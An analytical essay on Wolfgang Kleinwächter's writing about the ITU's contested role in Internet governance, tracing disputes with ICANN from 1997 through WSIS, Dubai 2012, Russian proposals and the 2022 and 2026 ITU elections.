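# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on the ITU's role in AI governance and AI for Good

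## The ITU, ICANN and the long dispute over who runs the Internet

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. Its member states use it to coordinate radio frequencies, agree on technical standards and promote the building of networks. Since the late 1990s some member states have also wanted it to take charge of the Internet's names and addresses, but the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private corporation in California, still coordinates them. In 2017 the ITU started a programme on artificial intelligence, AI for Good, and the question of how far its authority should reach now applies to AI as well.

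Wolfgang Kleinwächter, professor emeritus of Internet policy and regulation at Aarhus University in Denmark, has written about the first dispute for more than twenty years and took part in much of it, and he now writes about the second as well. In his 2026 CircleID post *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, he asked how different AI governance is from Internet governance.

### Kleinwächter's career and affiliations

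Kleinwächter taught at Aarhus from 1997 to 2015. In 2004 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed him to the Working Group on Internet Governance, which did preparatory work for the UN's 2005 compromise on the subject. He sat on ICANN's board of directors from 2013 to 2015. *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, his biography on the website of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert group he belonged to, also lists more than 50 ICANN meetings and a year chairing the committee that nominates ICANN's leaders. He has worked mostly on ICANN's side of the dispute, but he also went to the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai as a member of the German government's delegation and has advised the registry that runs China's national domain.

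Most of his current writing appears in two series. One is a yearly outlook on CircleID, a website for the Internet industry. His author page there, CircleID's *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, dates the first edition to 3 January 2013. The other is a series of monthly and quarterly reports on events in Internet governance, collected on DENIC's *Wolfgang Kleinwächter* page. DENIC is the registry for Germany's .de domain, and Kleinwächter is its special adviser on Internet governance. DENIC works within the system that ICANN coordinates, so it has a stake in the subject of the reports it publishes.

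### How the ITU and ICANN decide

The dispute is over critical Internet resources, meaning the domain names, IP addresses and root servers that the Internet needs to work as one network. An IP address is the number that identifies a machine on the network, and a domain name is the readable label that leads to it. Root servers hold the list of top-level domains, such as .com or .de, and whoever controls that list has real power. In a 2000 report to the ITU Council, *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses*, the ITU's Secretary-General judged that deleting a country's domain from the main root server would nearly amount to disconnecting the country.

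Member states govern the ITU, with one vote each. At a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years, they elect the leadership, adopt the strategic and financial plan and pass resolutions that set what the organisation may work on. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns against a wider ITU mandate, calls the conference the key event for the agency's future role. Companies may join as "sector members", which pay fees and get privileged access to standards documents, but the states set the mandate. The ITU cannot enforce its rules itself and relies on its members to do so, as the scholar Milton Mueller stresses on the blog of the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

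ICANN is a non-profit corporation under Californian law. Kleinwächter (2003), in *From Self-Governance to Public-Private Partnership*, described how its first bylaws limited the influence of governments. No government official could sit on the board. Governments could join a Governmental Advisory Committee, but the board only had to consider its advice and could reject it without giving a reason. A reform in 2002 obliged the board to explain a rejection and to look for a solution both sides could accept. Kleinwächter called this "something akin to veto power", which overstates it, since the board could still reject the advice. Through their committee, governments now also belong to what ICANN calls the "empowered community", which can dissolve the board if it breaks the bylaws.

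The ITU is the usual example of intergovernmental governance, and ICANN of multistakeholder governance. In the intergovernmental model, states may consult others but only states decide, while in the multistakeholder model they share rule-making with companies, civil society and the technical and academic community. In practice the ITU admits companies and ICANN listens to governments, so the difference is in who makes the final decision.

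### The failed plan of 1997 and the founding of ICANN

In the early 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, managed the domain name system almost alone, under contract to the US government. The company Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering names under .com, .net and .org. Postel wanted new top-level domains and more competition. His first plan, for 150 new domains, failed because it lacked US support, so he looked for allies.

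He found them in an ad hoc committee that brought the technical community together with a trademark association and two intergovernmental organisations, the ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The committee's plan, the "gTLD-MoU" (a memorandum of understanding on generic top-level domains), would have created seven new domains, let competing firms sell names in them, and moved the main root server from Virginia to Geneva. Eighty organisations signed the memorandum in Geneva on 1 May 1997, and the ITU became its depository. The ITU's Secretary-General, Tarjanne (1997), told the signatories he hoped people would later recognise a "historic coming together of the two cultures", telecommunications and the Internet.

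Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, wrote to Tarjanne to complain that he had not consulted the ITU's member states before signing. Two months after the ceremony, the Clinton administration proposed privatising the management of domain names instead. It developed this proposal in two policy papers in 1998, and ICANN was founded that October.

Kleinwächter reports in *Good Governance of the borderless Internet*, written around 2009, that the ITU's 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference in Minneapolis did not ratify the plan. According to his 2003 article, the conference accepted that the private sector should lead and left the plan out of its resolution. His most recent account, half a sentence in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, is worded in a way that suggests ratification by the ITU brought the plan down, but his longer account shows that he means the opposite.

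The ITU's report of 2000 confirms the sequence of events but emphasizes a different cause. Its history of the plan does not mention a failed ratification and instead attributes the change to the American response. The US government first proposed that its Department of Commerce license new registries itself, then issued a policy paper that would admit governments to the new corporation only as users or non-voting advisers. US opposition therefore seems to have ended the plan before the ratification failed.

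The US Department of Commerce kept the power to approve changes to the root, and its agreement with ICANN, which was meant to lapse after two years, was repeatedly renewed. China and Russia disliked this arrangement, and the European Union had already objected in 1998 that the American plan would make US jurisdiction over the Internet permanent. Kleinwächter wrote in 2003 that a growing number of governments "would prefer a treaty system over a trust system".

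In *The silent subversive* (2001), Kleinwächter treated ICANN as a possible pilot project for "co-regulation" among governments, industry and civil society. Two years later he argued that neither state regulation nor industry self-regulation would be enough alone, and he criticized ICANN for keeping its distance from the ITU while telephone numbering and Internet naming were converging. He was just as dry about the ITU. At its Marrakesh conference in October 2002, it claimed the leading policy role on public-interest matters such as security and sovereignty, and invited its members to join the discussions on names and addresses, but only thirty governments took part when ICANN's governmental committee met in Shanghai two weeks later.

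### The World Summit and "enhanced cooperation"

The UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, gave dissatisfied governments a better forum. At a preparatory meeting in September 2003, China proposed handing ICANN's functions to the ITU. Inter Press Service reported that India, South Africa, Brazil and Saudi Arabia backed the idea. Kleinwächter relays their argument that private leadership had suited an Internet with one million users, but one with a billion needed governments. Western states, companies, engineers and civil society groups answered that the existing arrangements worked and that government control would slow innovation and endanger free expression.

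The Geneva summit could not settle the matter and passed it to the Working Group on Internet Governance. Governments, companies and civil society took part as equals, which was unusual for the UN, and Kleinwächter thought the group's composition mattered as much as its report. He had already written in a mailing-list message (Kleinwächter 2004, in *Civil society activism and Communication-information policy*) that WSIS marked a turning point away from purely governmental diplomacy. Kleinwächter, who was a member of the group, later concluded that it had built a bridge between the American and Chinese positions, according to the cyber policy scholar Alexander Klimburg in CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*. He also said the group had shown that multistakeholder work is more a "methodology" than a model.

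The group defined Internet governance broadly, as the rules and programmes that governments, the private sector and civil society develop "in their respective roles". It could not agree on the hardest point, who should oversee the root, and listed four options, from full privatisation to a new intergovernmental body. Yoshio Utsumi, Tarjanne's successor at the ITU, wanted the debate to concentrate on ICANN's functions instead, but an ITU working group turned his proposal down, Tech Monitor reported. That disagreement is a reason not to treat the ITU as a single actor with a single ambition.

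In June 2005, the US government announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root. The Tunis Agenda, which the summit adopted that November, therefore left the question of control open. States agreed on some general principles, created the Internet Governance Forum for discussion without giving it power to make decisions, and promised a process of "enhanced cooperation". Both camps could cite parts of the text in their favour. Paragraph 35 makes policy authority over Internet-related public issues the sovereign right of states. In paragraph 55, states recognised that the existing arrangements, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, had worked well. Under paragraph 69, governments are to carry out their policy roles on an equal footing, but stay out of daily technical matters that don't affect public policy.

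Nobody defined enhanced cooperation, and the dispute continued over what the phrase meant. One camp took it to mean better communication among existing organisations, including ICANN and the ITU, while the other expected the process to produce a new intergovernmental mechanism. Kleinwächter correctly pointed out that the text contained no mandate for intergovernmental negotiations, but that did not prevent anyone from asking for them. India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN council for Internet policy. That led to a one-day consultation in Geneva, whose participants concluded that the concept needed more clarification. In late 2012 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to try again.

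### Dubai, 2012

By then the dispute had returned to the ITU. From 3 to 14 December 2012 its member states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that sets general principles for international telecommunications, according to *WCIT-12 Wrap Up* (2012) by ARIN, which hands out IP addresses in North America. Hamadoun Touré, now the ITU's Secretary-General, opened the conference by insisting that Internet governance was not up for discussion. But Russia soon submitted a draft that defined the Internet, Internet governance and a "national Internet segment". The United Arab Emirates, with China, Saudi Arabia and others, followed with a text that took over most of these definitions.

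Touré brokered a compromise in which the treaty would leave out the Internet and a non-binding text, Resolution 3, would address it. Kleinwächter published his analysis, *WCIT and Internet Governance* (2012), in CircleID within days, and focused on what the drafters had left out. They cited paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, on the sovereign right of states, but not paragraph 55, on the success of the existing system. They invited states and the Secretary-General to work on Internet policy inside the ITU, but did not mention ICANN or the engineers' own standards bodies. He thought a few added lines would have fixed this. But when delegates proposed adding paragraph 55, Saudi Arabia objected, and Russia threatened to bring back the rejected treaty text if anyone changed the resolution.

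The end was chaotic. At nearly two in the morning, with some delegations asleep, the chair asked for a show of hands to "measure the room's temperature". Between 50 and 60 delegations supported the resolution and 30 to 40 wanted it removed. The chair declared it part of the package, and said the next morning that the show of hands had not been a vote.

Kleinwächter asked whether the resolution was harmless or a "Trojan Horse". On one reading, he wrote, states could use the text to build a rival multistakeholder model within the ITU, under government leadership, and legalise it at the 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference. He added that Touré rejected any such scenario. Klimburg (2013), in *WCIT-12*, relayed the idea less tentatively, describing the rival model as a system that could replace the existing one.

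Mueller praised Kleinwächter's summary of the debate and called the Trojan Horse reading a "huge exaggeration". He argued that the resolution was not binding and the revised treaty did not contain the word "Internet", so the United States had won nearly everything it wanted but was treating the result as a defeat. In his view, the ITU was a weak and declining body with no control over the standards, names, numbers or routing that make the Internet work. He thought the danger came from states that wanted control, which they could pursue in many other places.

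Kleinwächter and Mueller were partly answering different questions. The refusal to add paragraph 55 is good evidence for Kleinwächter's suspicion about what some governments intended, but it cannot show that the ITU was able to deliver it. On that point Mueller's argument is stronger. He estimated that about two states were ready to sign the new treaty for every one that refused, but that the refusers accounted for perhaps two-thirds of the telecommunications and Internet economy. Such a majority can widen the ITU's formal mandate but cannot make network operators comply.

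Three weeks after Dubai, in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2013* (2013), Kleinwächter described the dispute as part of a possible "Cold Internet War" between states that put sovereignty first and a Western camp that backed the multistakeholder model, with "swing states" such as India, Brazil and South Africa in between. *NETmundial*, a scholarly article on the conference of that name, objects that talk of a digital cold war hid the economic and strategic interests of those who defended the status quo. This criticism applies less to Kleinwächter's text than to the slogan, since he noted that the swing states resented both Washington's special role in ICANN and the dominance of American companies.

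The US government removed the first of those grievances itself when it gave up its oversight of ICANN's core functions on 1 October 2016, as it had announced in 2014 that it would. Klimburg recalls that some diplomats considered the whole question solved. Kleinwächter disagreed, and he still asks in his outlook for 2026 whether governments will attempt another takeover.

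## Four views of what the ITU should do

Kleinwächter opposes state control of domain names and addresses, which he expects some governments to keep seeking, but he does not conclude that the ITU should stay out of Internet policy. The ITU's leadership describes the agency as one of many organisations that shape the Internet. Russia wants the ITU to be the place where states settle Internet policy, while the Internet Society and the European Union want it to keep to its existing mandate.

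### Kleinwächter: shared decision-making

In his CircleID outlook for 2026, published that January, Kleinwächter wrote that ICANN's "best safeguard" is "to do an excellent job". He argued that nobody needs an alternative if ICANN proves to be a neutral steward of critical Internet resources. He saw the new round of top-level domains, due to start in 2026, as a good opportunity to prove it. He was more worried about IP addresses, where governments were pressing harder for a say, because addresses can enable control and surveillance.

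AFRINIC, one of the world's five regional internet registries, is based in Mauritius and distributes IP addresses in Africa. Lawsuits and disputes over its governance have paralysed it for years. Smart Africa, an alliance led by African governments, proposed a Council of African Internet Governance, which set off a debate about a government takeover of address allocation. Kleinwächter called the affair a "stress test" and thought the multistakeholder system was passing it, a generous verdict given that the system had let one of its registries stop functioning properly. ICANN had opened a review of its criteria for regional registries to everyone concerned, and he saw no need for "external governmental help".

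In the outlook, Kleinwächter calls it nearly unavoidable that governments will play a bigger role in Internet governance, and equally unavoidable that companies, civil society and the technical and academic community will do the same in public policymaking. He expects each side to see the other's growing role as a threat. He thinks the "only way forward" is to better understand everyone's "respective roles and responsibilities" and to try new models of "shared decision making", which he traces to the Tunis Agenda of 2005.

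Kleinwächter recommends the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines for the next steps. Participants in NETmundial+10, a conference of governments and non-state groups, adopted them in April 2024 as non-binding advice on running a process open to all stakeholders. The first full draft for the 2025 WSIS review did not mention them, as he reported in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment from July to September 2025*. In the final text, the UN's member states "took note" of them, which in UN language is less than an endorsement.

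Kleinwächter also sees a role for the ITU in preparing for the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy from 2024. He sees the preparations as a chance for the UN secretariats in New York and Geneva, including the ITU's, to work "hand in hand" on multistakeholder cooperation. The WSIS review gave a special mandate for this to the UN Group on the Information Society, which brings together about 40 UN organisations. He also suggests repeating an experiment from that review, an informal "sounding board" that carried views between governments and other stakeholders.

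A Swiss government paper, which Kleinwächter summarised in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026*, sets out a more detailed division of labour. The Internet Governance Forum would identify issues and collect views from around the world. The ITU's yearly WSIS Forum would discuss how to carry out the summit's development goals. The UN Group would coordinate negotiations among states and hear other stakeholders through a new advisory group. Kleinwächter reported this plan without arguing for it, but it fits what he asks for. He wants the ITU's secretariat to help organise multistakeholder cooperation, which suggests that he is not an outright opponent of the ITU.

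### The ITU's leadership: one stakeholder among many

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who has led the ITU since January 2023, uses much of the same vocabulary. CENTR, an association of Europe's national domain registries, published an interview with her in *New ITU Secretary General* (2022), shortly before she took office. She called multistakeholder cooperation the "cornerstone" of an inclusive digital space and the ITU "an important stakeholder in this ecosystem". She said the agency worked closely with ICANN, the regional address registries and the Internet Society "on the basis of reciprocity".

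Her case for the ITU rests on its membership and on the people who are still offline. She said it is the only UN body with companies as members and the only standards body with governments as members. At the time, 2.7 billion people had no Internet access, and in the least-connected countries less than a tenth of the population was online. High prices, poor devices, missing skills, a lack of content in local languages and worries about safety also keep people offline, so new cables would not be enough. Governments, companies and aid organisations would have to work on these problems together, and the ITU is well placed to convene them because nearly every state belongs to it.

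The interviewer, Monika Ermert, asked Bogdan-Martin whether she would open the ITU to civil society. Bogdan-Martin welcomed more diversity but added that "how we do that is ultimately up to the ITU membership". As Secretary-General she could propose ways to bring in new voices. She named her youth strategy, a partnership on gender equality, a coalition that collects pledges for connectivity, and the WSIS Forum. None of these gives non-state participants a vote on what the ITU does.

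The ITU is most open to participants other than governments when its decisions are non-binding. IT-Online (2026) reported that industry, academia, civil society and engineers joined governments in adopting non-binding "Opinions" at the ITU's policy forum in the Bahamas in September 2026. By contrast, a sector member such as the Internet Society attends a Plenipotentiary Conference as an observer, with no vote and few chances to speak in the main meetings.

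Ermert also asked what role Bogdan-Martin expected the ITU to play in matters such as IP addressing. Bogdan-Martin described a large community in which the ITU is an "active voice", but did not say where its role should end. Perhaps she could not, since the member states set that limit. Her answer therefore does little to reassure anyone worried about what those states might decide. She was somewhat clearer when opening an ITU working group meeting in September 2025. According to the ITU's *Report of the Twenty-Second Meeting of the Council Working Group* (2025), she spoke of safeguarding critical Internet resources while upholding "openness, trust, and multistakeholder collaboration".

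### Russia: a place where states decide

Russia has made its case in that same group, the Council Working Group on International Internet-related Public Policy Issues. The group is open only to member states and advises the ITU Council, which guides the agency between Plenipotentiary Conferences. Russia submitted two papers for the group's September 2025 meeting.

The longer one is the Russian Federation's *Proposal to Improve Work of Council Working Group* (2025). Russia argues that the Tunis Agenda promised states a role in international Internet policy, but that twenty years later nobody has defined that role and the multistakeholder model has "artificially reduced" it. It says states have no political platform for making decisions together, because the Internet Governance Forum only holds discussions, on an agenda that changes every year, and ICANN's governmental committee deals only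 with matters tied to ICANN's operations. Russia wants the management of critical infrastructure to be "equitable, neutral, and immune to geopolitical challenges", and does not think the present system meets that standard. Its request is modest, a four-year work plan under which the group would produce recommendations. Its complaint that the group has sent the Council no recommendations in ten years is hard to dismiss.

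In the second paper, the Russian Federation's *Questionnaire on International Internet-related Public Policy Issues* (2025), Russia proposed an online survey of member states. Kleinwächter wrote in CircleID that it would ask them, among other things, whether a private corporation should manage critical Internet resources. None of the five questions is that direct. Russia wanted to ask:

- whether the Internet, or its technical core, is a global public good;
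- whether states have reached a common understanding of their role since 2005;
- whether existing law, such as the rules for radio and telecommunications, could apply to critical Internet infrastructure;
- whether states can manage the Internet nationally without international coordination;
- whether it is "necessary and possible" to oblige private companies to manage connectivity in the public interest.

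Kleinwächter's paraphrase conveys the direction of the questions, but his summary for DENIC is closer to the questionnaire's text. In that summary, he also reported that participants at a Russian conference in June 2025 had again discussed a new intergovernmental body to oversee names, addresses and protocols, but the questionnaire does not propose such a body.

Russia compares the Internet with radio and complains that it lacks similar coordination between states. States coordinate radio frequencies through the ITU because transmitters interfere across borders. Internet names and addresses also have to be unique worldwide, but ICANN and the regional registries already ensure this without a treaty. The comparison therefore supports Russia only where that private coordination fails.

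Russia gave more detail in its *Proposal to Improve the Work of the Council Working Group* (2025), prepared for the group's next meeting on 20 January 2026. It blamed an imperfect governance system for the fragmentation of the Internet and complained of the "privatization of the Internet by dominant digital platforms". It called the ITU the most appropriate place to discuss the rights and obligations of states. It also suggested principles to stop one state from interfering with another's Internet or deliberately cutting its connections. These ideas would appeal to a government whose country depends on foreign platforms and cables.

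Other parts of the paper are less reassuring. Russia listed "uncontrolled encryption" that prevents states from ensuring national security as a "misuse" of the Internet. It also wanted the group to consider alternatives to the Internet's basic protocols, and named QUIC and New IP, which Huawei had promoted at the ITU. The QUIC example undercuts the argument because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most Internet protocols, had already standardised it in 2021.

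Some governments share parts of Russia's complaint for their own reasons, and the clearest example is South Africa's concern about AFRINIC. Its delegate told the September meeting that the registry's paralysis threatened its finances, raised the risk of address fraud and endangered a service for 54 countries. Kleinwächter thought the system was coping with stress, but South Africa saw a weakness in the multistakeholder model because a legal dispute could paralyse it. The delegate spoke of the right of developing regions to govern their own critical Internet resources. But South Africa asked for an "African-led, multistakeholder solution" with help from neutral international bodies, not for ITU control.

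Rwanda, Uganda, Tanzania, Nigeria and South Africa then proposed a middle course in *Enhancing the Effectiveness of the Council Working Group* (2026). They wanted a voluntary list of themes, informal criteria for choosing topics, and a "policy-level reflection" on the Internet's stability that would neither set norms nor interfere with operations. Some members welcomed this, according to the ITU's *Report of the Twenty-Third Meeting of the Council Working Group* (2026), but others objected that critical Internet resources lay outside the ITU's mandate and that the technical community could not join the discussion. In April, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, Morocco and Tanzania (2026) submitted a paper under the same title to the ITU Council. That month the Russian Federation also submitted its *Proposal to improve the work of the Council Working Group* (2026) to the Council, and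 urged states to prepare positions for the Plenipotentiary Conference.

Canada had given the sharpest reply to Russia in September, saying that the Internet Governance Forum does shape policy and that ICANN's governmental committee advises on public policy, especially where ICANN's work touches national law. Canada was right about the committee. But Russia had complained that states had nowhere to make decisions, and by Canada's own account the forum makes no decisions and the committee only advises.

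Canada did better by asking when the working group would open to all stakeholders. Russia wrote of the equal participation of all states "along with other stakeholders", yet it wanted the work done in a group that excludes those stakeholders. The group only "noted" Russia's papers. Kleinwächter reported that even potential supporters of the questionnaire had called the matter complex and the group's mandate limited.

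### The Internet Society and the EU: keep to the mandate

In its background paper for the November 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, the Internet Society argued that existing organisations already do the work that some states want to give the ITU, and do it well. Its best example is technical standards. Anyone can take part in the IETF without membership or fees, anyone can use the resulting protocols, and networks adopt them voluntarily. The Internet Society fears that moving control over routing and addressing to the ITU would fragment the Internet.

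Some proposals would have governments make the senders of Internet traffic pay for its delivery. The Internet Society expects these to raise costs for small operators and hurt users in developing countries. It also opposes another treaty conference like the one in Dubai in 2012, because it could lead to binding rules on matters that engineers and multistakeholder bodies handle better.

The Internet Society still works with the ITU. It belongs to two of the agency's three sectors, has published a joint report with it on community networks, and wants connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline to be a priority. It also supports ITU studies on AI, provided they keep to the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, put a similar view more bluntly in an article for the think tank CEPA in late 2023. She called connecting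 the unconnected an "appropriate task" for the ITU and told the UN leadership in New York to "keep its hands off".

EU ministers approved a milder version on 8 June 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). They want an ITU that is "focused on its mandate" and avoids duplicating other bodies, with no new treaty conference and no nominal growth in the unit on which members' contributions are based. But they want the ITU to do more to help against interference with satellite navigation. They also accept a role for it beyond telephones and radio, supporting its work with other UN agencies on AI for sustainable development and citing the AI for Good summits as an example.

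The problem with this position is that member states set the ITU's mandate and can change it. The Internet Society itself traces the ITU's expansion into Internet-related studies to the Plenipotentiary Conference of 1998. Resolution 102 already concerns the ITU's role in public policy on "the management of Internet resources including domain names and addresses", and the Council has put the same subject on the working group's list of topics. The members who told the five African states that critical Internet resources were outside the ITU's mandate therefore overstated their case, because the ITU's members have authorised it to discuss policy about these resources, even though it has no authority to run them.

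Their other objection, that engineers could not take part, was stronger. *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, similarly attributes the controversy to states having sole decision-making power in the ITU.

### Who decides when stakeholders disagree?

Kleinwächter accepts the larger role for governments that the Internet Society hopes to contain, so he has more to explain about how that role would work. Suppose a government wants to put an address registry under state supervision, and the network operators and civil society groups refuse. "Shared decision making" does not specify whether the government can go ahead after consulting them or whether any one group can block the plan.

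The Tunis Agenda defines Internet governance in terms of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes", which is less than an agreement to share the decisions themselves. Other passages favour states. A paper about enhanced cooperation, available on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists among the Agenda's features that governments develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". Russia and Kleinwächter both start from the Agenda's failure to finish defining everyone's roles, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions.

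The argument continued after the 2025 WSIS review. The Internet Society reads the outcome as reaffirming the multistakeholder model. The RCC, a regional body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, describes it in English as favouring "a multilateral approach", though that may be a loose translation.

Kleinwächter's closest answer to the question of who decides is ICANN. Liaisons connect its governmental committee with the bodies that develop policy on names and addresses, but the board makes the decisions, and the empowered community can dissolve the board. This arrangement works inside a corporation with a narrow task and bylaws that its participants can enforce, and the UN has nothing comparable. The sounding board and the São Paulo Guidelines could give other stakeholders a better hearing before states decide, but neither gives them power over the result. Kleinwächter ran into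 this limit in the UN working group of 2004, which could not agree on who should oversee the root and left the choice to the governments.

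## From Bucharest to Doha: does the ITU still compete for control of the Internet?

The ITU held a Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest in autumn 2022 and another in Doha in November 2026. Kleinwächter wrote after Bucharest that the old conflict between the ITU and ICANN had lost its force, but before Doha he asked whether it was about to return.

### The Bucharest election

In Bucharest the member states chose a successor to Houlin Zhao of China, who had led the agency since 2015. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American director of the ITU's Development Bureau, campaigned on connecting the people who were still offline. Her opponent, Rashid Ismailov, was a former Russian deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei and run the mobile operator VimpelCom. In a joint statement of June 2021, his government and China's had called for a stronger ITU with more of their own representatives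 in its governing bodies, and defended each state's right to regulate its "national segment" of the Internet.

Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25, and a few days later Russia lost its seat on the ITU Council. Anyone who saw the election as a choice between two models of Internet governance could see these results as a crushing defeat for state control.

The war in Ukraine is a better explanation for the margin. Russia had invaded seven months earlier, and in March 2022 the UN General Assembly had condemned the invasion with 141 votes, almost exactly Bogdan-Martin's total. The ITU's ballot was secret, so nobody can check whether the same states voted both ways. That same autumn Russia also lost its seat on the council of the UN's aviation agency, where domain names were not an issue. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) also attributes Russia's continued exclusion from ITU leadership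 to the invasion. She managed the end of US oversight of ICANN for the American government, so she might have been expected to prefer the other explanation.

The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many governments want the ITU to have a say over names and addresses. A government could vote against the Russian candidate and later support resolutions to widen the ITU's mandate.

### "Leftovers from the past"

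In his outlook for 2023, published on CircleID that January, Kleinwächter listed the "defusing of the ITU-ICANN conflict" among the good news of 2022, because the controversy "didn't play a big role" in Bucharest and because Bogdan-Martin and ICANN's president, Göran Marby, had exchanged friendly letters. He did not mention the vote count. He expected Marby's successor to work with Bogdan-Martin on connecting the next billion users, a goal nobody opposed.

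He did notice that the old dispute still showed in the conference documents. They referred to Council Resolution 1306, a 2009 text on how the ITU handles Internet policy, and mentioned ICANN only in a footnote to Resolution 102. He called these references "leftovers from the past".

Resolution 102, on the ITU's role in Internet policy, dates from the 1998 Minneapolis conference. It concerns the management of names and addresses, but mentions ICANN, which coordinates them, only in a footnote. The footnote belongs to a passage about cooperation with other organisations, and lists ICANN with the regional address registries and the engineers' standards bodies as partners "on the basis of reciprocity", a phrase Bogdan-Martin also used about ICANN in her interview before taking office. ICANN's supporters may find the footnote irritating, but it takes nothing away from ICANN, and "leftovers" is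 a fair description on this point.

It is less fair to the resolution as a whole, which still gives the ITU work to do. In March 2026 the ITU Secretary-General submitted a report to the Council on activities under Resolution 102 and four related resolutions (ITU, 2026). In May the agency compiled documents on the same activities for the UN Secretary-General, citing an instruction in Resolution 102 in a separate notice (ITU, 2026). Most of this is routine paperwork, but Resolution 102 also gives member states grounds to keep discussing critical Internet resources inside the ITU, as Russia did in its working-group papers of 2025 and 2026.

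The resolution's wording limits the ITU only weakly. An earlier version, published by the ITU, recognises the agency's Internet-related activities as "undertaken within its mandate" for carrying out this and other ITU resolutions. The mandate therefore depends partly on the resolutions themselves, which member states can rewrite every four years.

Kleinwächter also oversimplifies who wanted control. In the 2023 outlook, he says that two former Secretaries-General, Yoshio Utsumi and Hamadoun Touré, claimed "primary responsibility and control" over names and addresses for governments in the ITU. Russia, Saudi Arabia and members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes Russia and China, supported them. But in 2012 he reported that Touré kept Internet governance out of the treaty negotiations in Dubai and rejected the idea of a rival model inside the ITU. By casting Touré as a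 leader of the campaign, Kleinwächter made the change of leadership look more decisive than it was. If the pressure came mainly from member states, a new Secretary-General could not end it.

Kleinwächter had a stronger reason for optimism elsewhere in the same article. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian minister called for deleting Russia's top-level domains from the root and no longer allocating IP addresses to Russian users. ICANN and the regional registries declared their solidarity with Ukraine but refused. Kleinwächter thought that agreeing would have opened "a Pandora's Box" and ended the Internet as we know it. Governments had worried for more than twenty years that whoever controlled the root could disconnect a country, and ICANN declined to do this to Russia. That doesn't guarantee it would refuse a similar request in the future, but it weakens Russia's complaint that the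 present system cannot withstand geopolitical pressure.

### Did Kleinwächter change his mind?

By late 2025 Kleinwächter was treating the question as open again. DENIC listed state oversight of critical Internet resources among the five topics that dominated the third quarter. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in September 2025*, he reported that the ITU working group had "again rejected" Russia's attempt to discuss such oversight, and that the issue would probably reach the next Plenipotentiary Conference (which the report places in Dubai instead of Doha). In January 2026 he wrote more carefully that the group "did not decide" on the Russian questionnaire, which is closer to the official record that the group only noted Russia's papers.

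In his outlook for 2026, also on CircleID, Kleinwächter wrote that "some ITU member states" could use the Doha conference to challenge the way domain names, IP addresses and root servers are managed. He listed earlier attempts that had failed, from the World Summit to "enhanced cooperation". The most recent came during the 2025 WSIS review, when some governments tried to set up an independent governmental track within the Internet Governance Forum. He then asked whether Doha would bring "the next round of this uphill battle".

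In 2026 Kleinwächter does not accuse the ITU's leadership of anything, and the challengers he has in mind are all states. The two outlooks can therefore be reconciled, since some members were still competing with ICANN after the leadership had stopped.

But Kleinwächter did not draw that distinction in 2023. He named the former leaders and their state supporters together and declared the whole conflict defused. "Leftovers from the past" would have been an odd phrase if he had thought the states were only waiting for a better moment. He does not say so, but he seems to have kept his view of the leadership and changed his view of the member states, probably because Russia's papers and the 2025 review gave him new evidence.

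Others in his field were also watching Doha closely. At ICANN's June 2026 meeting in Seville, Adam Peake of its European engagement team called the conference "the geopolitical focus for many stakeholders", according to ICANN's transcript (2026).

### The Doha elections

Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term as Secretary-General and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. She was re-elected on 12 November, the date of Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026), three days into a conference that lasted until the 27th.

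No government put up a rival candidate, which is more telling than her 164 votes. That total can't be fairly compared with her 139 in Bucharest, because delegates who wanted a different kind of ITU had nobody else to vote for. Russia and China may have been content with her or may have expected to lose, but either way they did not use the election to challenge her view of the ITU as one stakeholder among many.

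The other four top posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. The Estonian, Nele Leosk, unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the Development Bureau, which left Africa without a place in the leadership. Alexander reported these results with some satisfaction, arguing that the United States had largely prevailed, that "overt battles over Internet governance appear to be fading", and that the ITU could now concentrate on the 26% of people still offline.

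Alexander dates the breakthrough to 2016, when US oversight of ICANN ended. She says this took the force out of the charge that Washington controlled the Internet. She also points out that ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector as a member. The two organisations had previously kept their distance from each other.

Her explanation doesn't account for what happened two years after the American withdrawal. At the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai, the Arab Group proposed that the ITU play a role in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee on behalf of member states. In a summary, ICANN named Resolutions 101, 102, 133 and 180 as the texts that worried it most that year. Ending US oversight removed one grievance, but some governments still wanted more say over names and addresses through the ITU.

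Elections also do not settle what the agency does. Russia has been off the Council since 2022, yet it put forward plans for the Council's Internet working group in 2025 and 2026. China won a Council seat in Doha. Alexander published her article on 20 November, when delegates still had a week of negotiations left.

### The proposals before the conference

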